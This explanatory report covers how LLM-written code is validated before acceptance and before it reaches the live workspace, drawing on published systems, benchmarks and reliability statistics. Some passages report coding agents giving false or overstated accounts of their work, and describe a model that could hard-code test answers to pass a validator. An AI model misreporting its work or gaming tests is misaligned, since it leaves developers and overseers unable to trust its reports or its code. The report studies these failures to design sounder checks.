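# Testing LLM-written code before accepting it, and before writing it to disk

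## How a model's code reaches a project

A developer describes a function, a large language model returns code as text, and somebody has to decide whether to add that code to the project. Many coding systems leave the decision to a program, which runs the code through a fixed set of checks and tests and accepts it only if it passes. Software teams have long tested human-written code in much the same way before merging it. But a model can quickly produce many wrong attempts, and often nobody reads each one before it runs.

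In this report, a *candidate* is a program or change that a model has proposed and the system has not yet accepted. The *validator* is the fixed set of checks and tests that returns pass or fail for a candidate. The *acceptance gate* is the rule that a candidate is accepted only if the validator passes it. The *live workspace* is the set of files that people, programs or other agents read and rely on. The acceptance gate does not specify where the candidate is stored while the validator runs.

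### From request to file

Suppose the developer of an online shop asks for a function `amount_due(price, discount)`, which takes a price in cents and a percentage discount and returns what the customer owes.

The model usually replies with code surrounded by some explanation, so a program first has to extract the code. Models tend to put code between fence marks (rows of backticks), and the extractor takes whatever is between them. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that does this for a single Python file named `algorithm.py`. When the extractor finds no code, the system records an extraction failure as the result of that attempt and can include it in the model's next prompt.

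The code then has to go into a file. A *write-first loop* puts the candidate in the live workspace and validates it there. A *staged loop* validates the candidate in a private copy of the workspace and changes the live workspace only if the candidate passes. The *commit* is the step that makes a staged change part of the live workspace. A Git commit, which records a change in a project's version history, is one case of this.

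Iscan's validator then checks, in order, the program's syntax, undefined names, required interface, imports, whether it runs, and how it behaves, stopping at the first failure. The syntax and undefined-name checks are *static checks*, which examine the program's text without running it. Static checks will catch a missing bracket or a misspelled variable, but not whether the discount is calculated correctly. They can also miss much cruder problems. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined how well an automated tool had prepared Python projects to run. Static analysis passed 90% of the projects, but only 38% passed when an AI agent checked, inside the prepared environment, whether the packages they depend on would import.

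A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with a known answer:

```python
def test_ten_percent_off():
    assert amount_due(2000, 10) == 1800
```

A *regression test* checks that something that already worked still works. If the shop's invoice page passed its test yesterday and the new function breaks the page, that test fails today. Benchmarks for coding systems often use both kinds of evidence. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch, meaning a set of line edits, as good only if the tests that failed before it now pass and the listed tests that passed before it still pass.

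All of this means running unvetted code, so engineers use a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should keep a program from reaching the machine around it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, describes a sandbox that combined a container system that emulates the host's resources with firewall rules that blocked all network traffic the experiment did not need. It was meant to stop generated programs from altering the host, lingering on it or sending data out. Such a sandbox protects the host machine, but a live project kept inside it is still exposed to the generated code.

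Finally, the system keeps the candidate if it passes validation. If it fails, the system discards it or, more often, sends the error back to the model and tries again.

A *coding agent* carries out much of this sequence by itself. He and colleagues define an agent as a model that proposes actions, paired with a *harness*, ordinary deterministic code that executes or refuses them. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes a typical loop in which the agent inspects the issue and the repository, searches and reads files, edits code, runs commands or tests, and submits a patch. The benchmark then discards the agent's container, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original repository with the network switched off, and decides the result by running tests that the agent never saw.

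### Two questions about the payment function

Suppose the shop's system needs three attempts. The first version returns the discount instead of the discounted price, so a 2,000-cent order at 10% off costs the customer 200 cents, and the unit test above fails. The second version returns 1,800 and passes that test. But another test requires an error for any discount above 100%, and at 120% the second version returns a price of −400 cents instead. The third version passes both tests, and the system keeps it.

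Was the version we kept tested? Yes. The system has *acceptance safety*: it reports or uses nothing as accepted unless the validator passed it.

The example so far doesn't show whether an untested version was ever in the project. If the system saved each version into the shop's real payments file and then ran the tests, all three sat there untested for a while, and a checkout page that loaded the file at the wrong moment could have sold goods at a tenth of their price. If the tests ran on a private copy, only the third version entered the project. *Write-time safety* means that no candidate changes the live workspace unless it has already passed the tests. Iscan's description of PYTHALAB-MERA separates write-time safety from testing code before accepting it. *Rollback*, restoring an earlier state after a change, can put the old payments file back, but the checkout page may already have read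 the bad one.

Neither property guarantees that the code is correct. A wrong candidate can pass because no test exercises its mistake (a *false acceptance*), and a correct one can fail for other reasons, such as a missing package on the test machine (a *false rejection*).

It is easy to tell whether a single function was tested before it was accepted. This is harder over a long agent session, because an agent can edit a file after its last test run and then report that everything works. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). This figure also includes faulty technical explanations and misread observations, so it is not the rate of untested code. In a separate collection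 of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent added calls to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist, but its routine discarded every chunk of SQL because each chunk began with a comment. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, also found builders claiming to have finished work when their own records contradicted them. Evidence for acceptance safety therefore has to be a validator's record for the exact version that the system kept, not the agent's own report.

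### History: execution as a filter

Running machine-generated programs to filter them is older than language models. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of the field, traces repair guided by a test suite to work by Stumptner and Wotawa in the mid-1990s on a toy language. The best-known early system, GenProg, came later from the University of Virginia. It deleted, added and replaced pieces of a faulty C program, using the failing test to detect the bug and the passing tests to detect new damage. Its largest evaluation reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. Researchers call this approach generate-and-validate, and *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) warned that test suites are rarely exhaustive. From 2021, language models generated the candidate programs. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a Codex model and looked for one that passed the unit tests.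 *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that sampled programs on a massive scale, filtered and clustered them, and reached roughly the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied repeated sampling to real GitHub issues. One attempt per issue solved 15.9% of them, while with 250 attempts at least one passed the tests on 56%. Some pipelines use tests to rank patches. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes systems that run regression tests on every generated patch and keep the patches with the fewest failures, so a patch that fails some tests can still be chosen.

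### Why run the code when the model could rate it

A model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and when prompted it will also estimate its chance of success. Either number could be used to filter code with almost no extra computation. Chen and colleagues tested the first on 164 small Python problems. Their fine-tuned model solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. Generating 100 samples and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability raised that to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. The last figure is an upper limit, because the same tests were used to choose and score the samples, so any wrong program they accepted was counted as correct. Even so, for about a third of the problems, the model had written a program that passed, but the one with the highest average log-probability failed.

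Asking a model how likely its code is to be correct does not help much on larger tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 repository tasks to three frontier models of the time and had each model estimate the chance that its finished patch was correct. The agents that reviewed the patches could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
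|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Raising the threshold could compensate for overconfidence, but the AUROC scores in the last column are a more serious problem. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised Claude's score to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.57 but did not improve GPT's. With only 100 tasks, the error bars are wide.

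There is still a case for filtering code by the model's confidence. In *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sample 20 programs for the same request and show the developer code only if the programs are similar, on the idea that a model that can solve a problem will solve it consistently. On Python problems, this method reached an AUROC between about 0.64 and 0.74 with four small models and added around 0.4 seconds per request. The researchers object to generated tests because the tests may be wrong, running them requires every dependency, and an unvetted program might delete files. These objections are valid, but a sandbox would guard against deleted files, and even at an AUROC of 0.74, roughly one in four success-failure pairs is ranked in the wrong order.

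The better argument for judging patches without running them is the amount of work that testing takes. He and colleagues point out that a single test verdict can require a checkout, a build, a container and a test run, and that training a model can involve judging on the order of 100,000 patches at a time. In their alternative, an agent must trace each sampled test through the code and cite the lines it relied on before giving a verdict. On 128 patches, half of them bad, this raised one model's F1 score for catching bad patches (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) from 0.256 with a plain reading of the code to 0.543, which is still far below what running the tests would give. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) similarly describes judging without execution as easier to operate but potentially less reliable, and sometimes more responsive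 to style than to function.

### When the code cannot run

According to *SelfPiCo* (2024), 75% of code snippets cannot run directly because variables, functions or outside packages are missing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *AgentExecutor*. A snippet checks that `value` is not empty, strips the trailing slash from it and stores the result on an object named `self`, but it defines neither `value` nor `self`. Their system has agents write the missing lines, here by setting `value` to `"/static/"` and creating a stand-in object for `self`. With such additions, it executed 94% of the lines in snippets from the question site Stack Overflow and 90% in functions from open-source projects. A line that runs on an invented value may still do the wrong thing in the real program.

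Missing packages are the other common obstacle, though they caused only about a tenth of the failures in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had three coding agents write 300 complete projects and ran each one on a clean machine with only the packages that the agent had listed. 68.3% of the projects ran as delivered (89.2% in Python, 61.9% in JavaScript and 44.0% in Java). Most failures came from errors in the code itself, such as malformed syntax, wrong file paths and variables that the program never set, so a gate would have been right to reject those projects.

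A sound candidate is harder to handle when nobody has managed to get the existing project running. Zhou and colleagues describe a smart-home extension whose installation failed because of a conflict between package versions. The setup tool repeated similar commands, switched to a different installer, and ended up with the wrong versions and more errors. On their 100 Python projects, Claude Code produced a working setup for 73%, while their own system, which reuses fixes from earlier failures, did so for 92%. Where setup fails, tests can't be used to distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. Since the candidate has not passed, the acceptance gate keeps it out until someone repairs the environment.

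## Two documented pipelines that write at different points

PYTHALAB-MERA, Iscan's system for a single Python file, saves each candidate to that file before testing it. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes PerfOrch, which passes coding problems among five language models and tests each candidate in a temporary directory. Both systems reject programs that fail their tests, so the accepted programs alone would not show this difference.

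### One attempt in PYTHALAB-MERA

The language model in PYTHALAB-MERA is *frozen*, meaning its weights never change. The controller, an ordinary program around the model, does the learning by choosing what to put in each prompt. A prompt contains the task, the current file, the history of earlier attempts, the last failure report and some records from memory.

The model replies with a complete source file, and the controller extracts the code, saves it as `algorithm.py` and starts the validator. For the shop's `amount_due` function, the six checks might catch mistakes like these, in the order in which they run:

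| Check | A mistake it might catch |
|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket |
| Undefined names | `prcie` where the program means `price` |
| Interface contract | A function that takes only the price and no discount |
| Import | A package that the machine doesn't have |
| Runtime | A crash when the function runs |
| Behaviour | An answer of 200 cents where the customer owes 1,800 |

Stopping at the first failure, which engineers call *fail-fast*, saves time because checking a file for syntax errors takes much less work than running it. But the model gets a report of only one fault at a time. If its version of `amount_due` has both a misspelled variable and the wrong formula, the first report includes only the misspelling. Iscan's experiments allowed three attempts per run, so a program with several layers of mistakes could run out of attempts before the validator checked its arithmetic.

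The later checks have to run the model's code. In Python, loading a file runs its top-level statements, so generated code can start running as early as the import check. The validator launches only commands from a fixed list, stops them after a time limit and cuts off long output. But a permitted command can still start a program that deletes files, and Iscan does not claim formal safety.

If the candidate fails, the controller adds the failure report to the history and prompts the model again. If it passes, the controller returns the program and stores its functions in a library for later tasks. It strips out their documentation, standardises their local variable names and gives each one a fingerprint. Later prompts can include these functions, but the controller never pastes them into a program itself. A wrongly accepted program can therefore influence later ones, though those must also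 pass the validator.

Every attempt also produces a score, which the controller turns into a reward for the choices that led to it, including some made several attempts earlier. The size of each update is the product of a weight *w* and a learning signal δ. The controller caps the weight at *w*<sub>max</sub> and clips the signal to the range from −Δ to Δ, so no update can be larger than *w*<sub>max</sub>Δ. This limits how much one odd result can change the controller's later choices, but it does not prove that those choices improve. The reward does not affect acceptance, so a candidate that does well on five checks and fails the sixth still fails.

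### An acceptance rule that is true by definition

Iscan writes the acceptance rule as

A = V × J

where each letter stands for 0 or 1. A is 1 if the system accepts the candidate, and V is 1 if the candidate passes the validator. J is the verdict of an optional judge, such as a second language model that reviews the code. Without a judge, J counts as 1 and the validator decides alone.

The validator's score is multiplied by the judge's, so a program that gets 0 from either is rejected. Adding a judge therefore can't admit a wrong program that the validator would have rejected, but it may reject correct programs that the validator would have accepted. The reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely distinguish good patches from bad ones, and a judge of that quality would reject correct programs nearly as often as wrong ones.

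The paper also gives each candidate a cost based on the validator's result, and includes a proposition that the cost is zero exactly when the system accepts the candidate. This follows from the definitions, because the cost and the acceptance decision come from the same gate. The proposition would hold even if the validator passed every program, so it isn't evidence that the code is correct. Iscan classes the proposition as a formal equivalence and notes separately that an accepted program may not meet requirements that the checks don't cover.

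### When there is no behaviour check

PYTHALAB-MERA runs a behaviour check only if the task has one, and it accepts a candidate that passes whatever checks are available. Acceptance can therefore rest on quite different amounts of evidence. The shop's first version of `amount_due`, which returned the discount instead of the discounted price, has valid syntax, defines all its names, takes the right two arguments, needs no missing packages and runs without crashing. Only the behaviour check, the last in the table, would reject it. On a task without one, the system could accept the function with no failed checks.

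A designer has to decide whether a skipped check counts as a failure. If it does, the system can never accept anything on a task without behaviour tests. If the gate ignores skipped checks, the system can work on those tasks, but a pass there means much less. Fail-fast validation also skips checks, because it stops at the first failure. Those skips are harmless, since that failure already determines the result.

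A simple "pass" or a total score can hide which checks ran. Iscan's GRACE, an experimental extension of PYTHALAB-MERA, does keep track of this. It stores lessons from attempts that improved on the previous one, and it measures improvement partly by the number of checks passed, excluding any the validator skipped. An acceptance record also needs to show which checks ran. If it read "Passed five checks, behaviour not tested", the shop's developer would know to try a few prices by hand.

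### Saving the file before testing it

Iscan's published algorithm saves the candidate as `algorithm.py` immediately before validating it. Iscan acknowledges that the system in the experiments also wrote programs to the file before validating them, so validation controlled only whether the system accepted a program. The paper distinguishes acceptance safety from write-time safety but doesn't formally define either, so it is unclear, for example, whether writing to a file that nobody is reading would violate write-time safety.

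The software's supporting documents include notes on a staged design that would validate code before writing it to disk. Iscan warns readers to treat these notes as background, because the measured runs did not have this protection.

The order matters most when every attempt fails. If the model produces three wrong versions of `amount_due`, the algorithm returns a failure and the last validation report but doesn't restore the original file, so the third wrong version stays in `algorithm.py`. If the third reply had contained no code, the second wrong version would be there instead, because the controller writes nothing when extraction fails. The system correctly accepts none of these versions and reports failure, but a developer who opens the file finds an ordinary-looking program with nothing to mark it as rejected.

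This hardly mattered in Iscan's experiments, which ran on one laptop with a dedicated file, but it would matter a good deal if the file were the shop's payments module.

### Eight passes out of nine

In the main experiment, Iscan had a small local model, qwen3:4b, write programs for Q-learning, SARSA and value iteration, three textbook methods for finding the actions that earn the most reward. Iscan ran each task three times, with up to three attempts per run, and compared PYTHALAB-MERA with GRACE and with a simpler baseline in which the model refines its own code.

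| System | Runs that passed | 95% interval for the pass rate | Average attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement baseline | 0 of 9 | 0 to 0.299 | 3.00 | 700 seconds |
| PYTHALAB-MERA | 8 of 9 | 0.565 to 0.980 | 1.56 | 294 seconds |
| GRACE extension | 0 of 9 | 0 to 0.299 | 2.78 | 1,367 seconds |

The gap is large, but the intervals overstate the strength of the evidence. They are calculated as if the nine runs were independent, but each system tried the same three tasks three times. In a broader comparison of 11 tasks, run once each, PYTHALAB-MERA passed all 11 and the other two systems each passed 10.

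It is also hard to say what caused the gap, because Iscan ran no *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. PYTHALAB-MERA passed all three value-iteration runs on the first attempt, before there was any failure report from the current run to learn from, so its advantage there must have come from something in the first prompt or from luck. GRACE kept PYTHALAB-MERA's model, validator and acceptance rule, and added only some stored repairs and hints to the prompt, yet the passes fell from eight to none. Iscan counted one GRACE run as a failure because it ended in a software error, but the other eight runs failed too. Either this small model is extremely sensitive to what its prompt contains, or the extension had faults of its own.

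*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) followed this up by testing whether error information helps small frozen models. The study used 40 hard cases and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and gave each method four attempts per case. At least one attempt passed the visible tests in 10 cases when the prompt described real errors, and in 12 when a placebo prompt kept the layout but left out the facts about the error. Training gave similar results. A model with extra weights trained on real errors passed in 8 cases, the same as the untouched model, while one trained on errors shuffled between tasks passed in 10.

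These differences are too small to show that the placebos were better, and İşcan did not test whether the methods were equivalent. The models were also smaller than the one in the PYTHALAB-MERA experiment. But that experiment had no placebo, so the form of its prompts could explain some of the advantage that İşcan attributes to memory and retrieval.

The follow-up also defines success more strictly. Passing the visible tests is only a first screening, and a "true unlock" requires the same candidate to pass a second set of tests that the prompt never reveals. İşcan planned to run the hidden tests only if the screening showed a benefit from error information. It showed none, so all of the counts above are passes on visible tests. The 8 of 9 is likewise a count of programs that passed the system's own validator.

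None of these experiments compared writing code to disk before testing it with writing it afterwards. All three systems in the main PYTHALAB-MERA experiment used the same target file, validator and limit on attempts. The result is evidence about how often a controller can get a small model's code to pass validation, not about whether to write the code to disk before testing it.

Iscan also ran the automated tests for PYTHALAB-MERA's own code, and 201 of 203 passed. One failing test checked that GRACE was on by default, but the released settings turn it off. The other checked that the software delayed its rejection of a forbidden memory path, but the current version raises an error immediately. A strict gate would have rejected the whole package over these mismatches, and the developer would have had to work out whether the tests or the program was out of date.

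### Testing in a temporary directory

PerfOrch sorts a problem into a category, such as string processing or number theory, and has the model with the best record for that category and programming language write a solution. It places the code in an isolated temporary directory, compiles it if the language requires that, and runs the full test suite with a limit of 180 seconds. It accepts the candidate only if the process ends with exit code 0, which conventionally means success. This check is simple, but it depends on the test program returning a different code whenever a test fails. It also rejects a correct program that needs more than three minutes.

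When a candidate fails, PerfOrch passes it to the models with the best debugging records, one after another, and takes the first repair that passes. Switching models can help because a model often repeats its own mistake. On one problem about a number sequence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mishandled the first term. When it tried to repair the code, it fixed that term but broke the rule for odd-numbered terms. Grok 3, given the same faulty program, wrote a version that passed.

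The models then try to make a working program faster or reduce its memory use. The new version must pass all the tests again, and it must also cut either running time by more than 1.2% or average memory by more than 0.4%, depending on the goal. Chen and colleagues set these thresholds just above the largest errors they found in their measuring tools. If the new version falls short, PerfOrch discards it and restores the earlier one. In one case, this round cut running time from 22,160 milliseconds to 136 by replacing a program that checked every possible triple of numbers with one that counted remainders.

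Across 4,640 problems from four benchmarks, PerfOrch had the highest success rate in all twelve combinations of benchmark and language, beating the strongest competitor by an average of 8.19 percentage points. However, the gate appears to use the same tests as the final scoring. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, PerfOrch solved 917 and ran out of attempts on the other 223. Every program the gate accepted was therefore also scored as correct, as we would expect if the gate and the final scoring used the same tests.

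Those 223 failures used an average of 13,442 tokens each (the chunks of text that models produce), against 1,112 for a solved task, and together they took up about three-quarters of the output. That share depends on how many tasks the system fails. On APPS, another of the benchmarks, PerfOrch failed only 66 tasks, and the 934 it solved took up about 76% of the output. PYTHALAB-MERA stops after three attempts, which limits the tokens it uses on tasks it can't solve but risks giving up too soon on others.

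One problem shows what running the tests adds to the models' own judgement. The task is to sort a list of whole numbers by the sum of their digits, with a minus sign applying only to the first digit. The digits of −12 therefore add up to −1 + 2 = 1. All five models ignored the sign and got 3. A filter like Li and colleagues', which accepts programs when they resemble each other, could easily have approved this shared mistake. PerfOrch's gate rejected every version because the test suite included the unusual case. Without that case, it would have accepted the first version.

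Because of the temporary directory, a failed candidate never replaces a file in anyone's project. The directory gives less protection against what the code does while it runs, since a program can open files outside its own folder unless a sandbox prevents it. PerfOrch's experiments also don't use a real project. The system takes a single function's description and tests and returns a program. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could serve as one stage in a larger system that finds the right place in a repository, supplies the tests and integrates the result. That larger system would handle the commit. If it pasted the accepted function into the live project and only then ran the project's other tests, the combined system would be a write-first loop with a staged test inside it.

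## What a passed validation establishes

PerfOrch and PYTHALAB-MERA keep their candidates in different places, but both accept a program on the same kind of evidence. A pass establishes only that the validator ran a particular version of the program in a particular environment and got the expected results on the inputs it tested. A developer needs further assumptions to conclude that the program will also work on other inputs, on another machine or next month.

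*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a function that looks up an item in the list alpha, beta, gamma and should return a default value for any position outside the list. One candidate repair handles positions that are too high but not negative ones. It passes four tests, at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4. At position −1 it returns gamma instead of the default, because Python counts negative positions from the end of a list. Repeating the same four tests would never reveal this error. The function only has to handle the eight positions from −3 to 4, and a validator that tries all eight rejects the repair.

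Testing every possible input is occasionally feasible for real code. With whole-number discounts from 0 to 100% and prices up to 100,000 cents, `amount_due` has about ten million possible inputs, which a computer can run quickly. But the validator would also need the right answer for each one, and a program that could supply those answers would already be a working `amount_due`. Most programs have far too many inputs to try, so the developer has to reason from a sample.

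### The chance that an accepted program is correct

Three numbers determine how much to trust an accepted candidate. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *t* the chance that a correct candidate passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes (the false-acceptance rate).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates for a hard task and only 5% are correct, so *p* = 0.05. The validator passes every correct candidate (*t* = 1) and one wrong candidate in ten (*f* = 0.10). It then passes all 50 correct candidates and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Of the 145 that pass, 50 are correct, or 34.5%. In general,

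P(correct, given a pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Nearly two-thirds of the accepted code here is wrong, even though the validator catches 90% of wrong programs, because so many of the candidates were wrong to begin with. This follows from Bayes' rule.

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) writes the same result in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see what would improve reliability. Before validation, the odds that a candidate is correct are 1 to 19. A pass multiplies them by *t*/*f*, here 10, giving 10 to 19. For accepted code to be 95% reliable, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 361, to 19 to 1. The validator could then let through no more than about 0.28% of wrong candidates. A better model would also help. If half its candidates were correct, code accepted by the original validator would be 91% reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to filtering mathematical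 solutions for training data and likewise shows that a larger share of passes are false when the model is weaker.

Rejecting correct programs also lowers the quality of accepted code. If the validator failed half of the correct candidates, an accepted one would be correct only 21% of the time. When a model writes the tests, some of the expected answers will be wrong, so correct programs can fail. *CVeDRL* (2026) works out when such a test is still worth running. Suppose a test has, on average, a 25% chance of reaching the faulty part of a wrong program. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, a pass then raises confidence in the program only if more than 80% of the tests have the right expected answer, and lowers it if fewer do.

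A second validator as good as the first would multiply the odds by 10 again, to 100:19, and raise the reliability to 84%. But this works only if the wrong programs that got past the first validator are no more likely than other wrong programs to get past the second. Two test suites that both omit discounts above 100% will both pass code that mishandles them. Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight such judges.

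### What happens when the system retries

With the original validator, each attempt has a 14.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes is 1 − 0.855<sup>N</sup>. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with correct code is this number multiplied by 34.5%, the chance that code that passes is correct.

| Attempts allowed | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Nothing accepted |
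|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 33.0% | 62.7% | 4.4% |

With up to 20 attempts, the system ends up accepting wrong code about 63% of the time, even though its validator is as strict as before. Retrying makes the system more likely to accept something, but doesn't change how likely accepted code is to be correct. If accepting a wrong program does more than about half as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it would be better for this system to accept nothing.

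The calculation assumes that attempts at a task are independent, and that each has the same chance of being correct and the same chance of wrongly passing. A developer who applies one average *p* to many tasks also assumes that the tasks are equally hard, which is rarely true. Iyengar describes a small Llama model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

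When tasks differ in difficulty, accepted code also becomes less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that on half the tasks 10% of candidates are correct, and on the other half none are. The average is still 5%, and a candidate accepted on the first attempt is correct 34.5% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, this falls to 28%, because the system finishes most of the feasible tasks early and then keeps trying on the impossible ones, where anything it accepts must be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that false acceptances of real code also became more common as the number of attempts grew. When they counted a wrong acceptance as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

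The independence assumption also fails when the model reads its last failure report. The report may help it write a correct program, which raises *p*, but it may also help it write an incorrect program that passes the tests, which raises *f*.

### What 300 clean runs show

The formula needs a false-acceptance rate, which a developer seldom knows. Random testing does not require that rate because it measures the share of real inputs on which one particular program fails.

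Suppose the shop's developer picks 300 real orders at random, runs `amount_due` on each and finds no mistakes. A program that fails on a share *r* of real orders has a (1 − r)<sup>300</sup> chance of passing all 300, which is 4.9% for *r* = 1%. So the developer can say, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on no more than about 1% of orders. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the general rule that after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

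The 95% means that a program with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It isn't the chance that this program is good, which also depends on where the program came from. If 5% of candidates are correct and all the others fail on exactly 1% of orders, a candidate that passes all 300 is correct only 52% of the time. If the others fail on 5% of orders, almost none of them will pass. Random testing is therefore much better at removing programs that fail often than programs with rare faults.

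The second version of `amount_due` returned a negative price for a 120% discount. If one order in 10,000 has such a discount, 300 random orders will miss this fault 97% of the time. A developer who thinks to try 120% will find it at once, but 300 hand-picked tests don't give a 1% bound, because nobody knows how much of real use they represent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. The simple calculation also requires independent draws, and 300 orders from a single afternoon's sale may be much alike.

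With ordinary confidence bounds, the developer must also choose the number of tests in advance. Ray and Thakkar point out that these bounds no longer hold if the developer looks at the results before deciding when to stop. They use bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the developer can stop at any time.

Showing very high reliability takes an impractical number of tests. A failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure to show. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over ten hours. Testing a single copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. According to *Software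 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

### Choosing among candidates and repairing them

The 1% bound applies to a single program. Suppose instead that the model writes 20 candidates, the developer then picks the 300 random orders, and the system keeps a candidate that passes them all. With 20 candidates, a bad one has 20 chances to be lucky. The chance that any candidate with a failure rate of at least ε gets through is at most 20e<sup>−300ε</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

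ε = ln(20 / 0.05) / 300 ≈ 0.02

so the bound loosens from about 1% to about 2%. This is a standard result from learning theory, which Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, use to work out how many random tests a program needs before further ones stop reaching new code. Because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm, even 1,000 of them would loosen the bound only to 3.3%.

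This correction is needed even if the tests are secret. Lu imagines a hidden test chosen at random from a set and, for each test in the set, a wrong candidate that passes only that test. With 20 of each, the first candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, that rules out one test, so the second candidate's chance is 1 in 19, and the twentieth is certain to pass if the others have failed. The system will therefore accept a wrong program within 20 candidates, even though nobody saw the test. If it chose a new test at random for each candidate, the chance of accepting a wrong program within 20 candidates would be 64%.

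Repair is more damaging because the candidates are no longer fixed in advance. When a validator reports that `amount_due(2000, 10)` returned 200 instead of 1,800, the model can use that input in its next program. At the extreme, it could write a program that stores all 300 test orders with their right answers and returns nonsense for everything else. That program would pass every test and fail on almost every new order, so the clean runs put no limit on its failure rate. The calculation with 20 candidates doesn't help, because it would now have to count every program the model might have written in response to any failure report. If the validator returned only "fail", the 2% bound would still hold, because the model would learn nothing about the test inputs that it could use in its next program.

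Repair is still worthwhile. In data reproduced by Butler and Finelli, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed, but on only 0.08% after the sixth was fixed. But each repair creates a new program, so the developer needs new evidence to know how good it is.

The remedy is to let the model repair its code against one set of tests, freeze the final version, and then run it on 300 new random orders. The 1% bound applies again, provided the model has never seen these orders and the program cannot access them while it runs. If the program fails and the model sees why, those orders become repair tests too, and the next version needs another fresh set. Lu shows how to control the total risk by dividing it among the checks. A developer who wants to allow up to five final checks with a 5% overall risk can give each check a 1% risk. Keeping the 1% bound on failures then takes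 about 460 new orders per check.

### Proof covers every input but only the written property

Formal verification aims to show that no input makes the program fail. Somebody states a property in a precise language, a person or a model writes a proof that the program has it, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows. Stroebl and colleagues contrast proof checkers with unit tests because a proof checker does not pass false proofs. In the formula, *f* is zero, so twenty failed proofs waste time but don't make a twenty-first that passes any less trustworthy.

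However, the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For `amount_due`, a reasonable first attempt might be that, for any price and any discount from 0 to 100%, the result is at least zero and no more than the price. The shop's first version, which returned the discount instead of the discounted price, satisfies this property. A 10% discount on 2,000 cents gives 200, which is between 0 and 2,000, and the result stays within range for every other allowed input too. So a proof checker would correctly accept a program that charges 200 cents for an order that should cost 1,800, while the single unit test from earlier would reject it. A stronger property specifying the exact amount for every price and discount would rule out this error.

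Writing a good property can be harder than writing the program. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the tests far more demanding in a benchmark where models write both code and formal specifications. GPT-5.5's score fell from 96.83% to 86.24% for code and from 68.78% to 44.44% for specifications. More than half of its specifications were therefore faulty, for example because they allowed wrong outputs. When the same model writes the program and the specification, it may also make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed despite it.

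A proof also relies on a description of how the program runs. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, treats numbers as mathematical integers, which can grow without limit, so it can't certify programs that depend on numbers wrapping around when they become too large for the machine.

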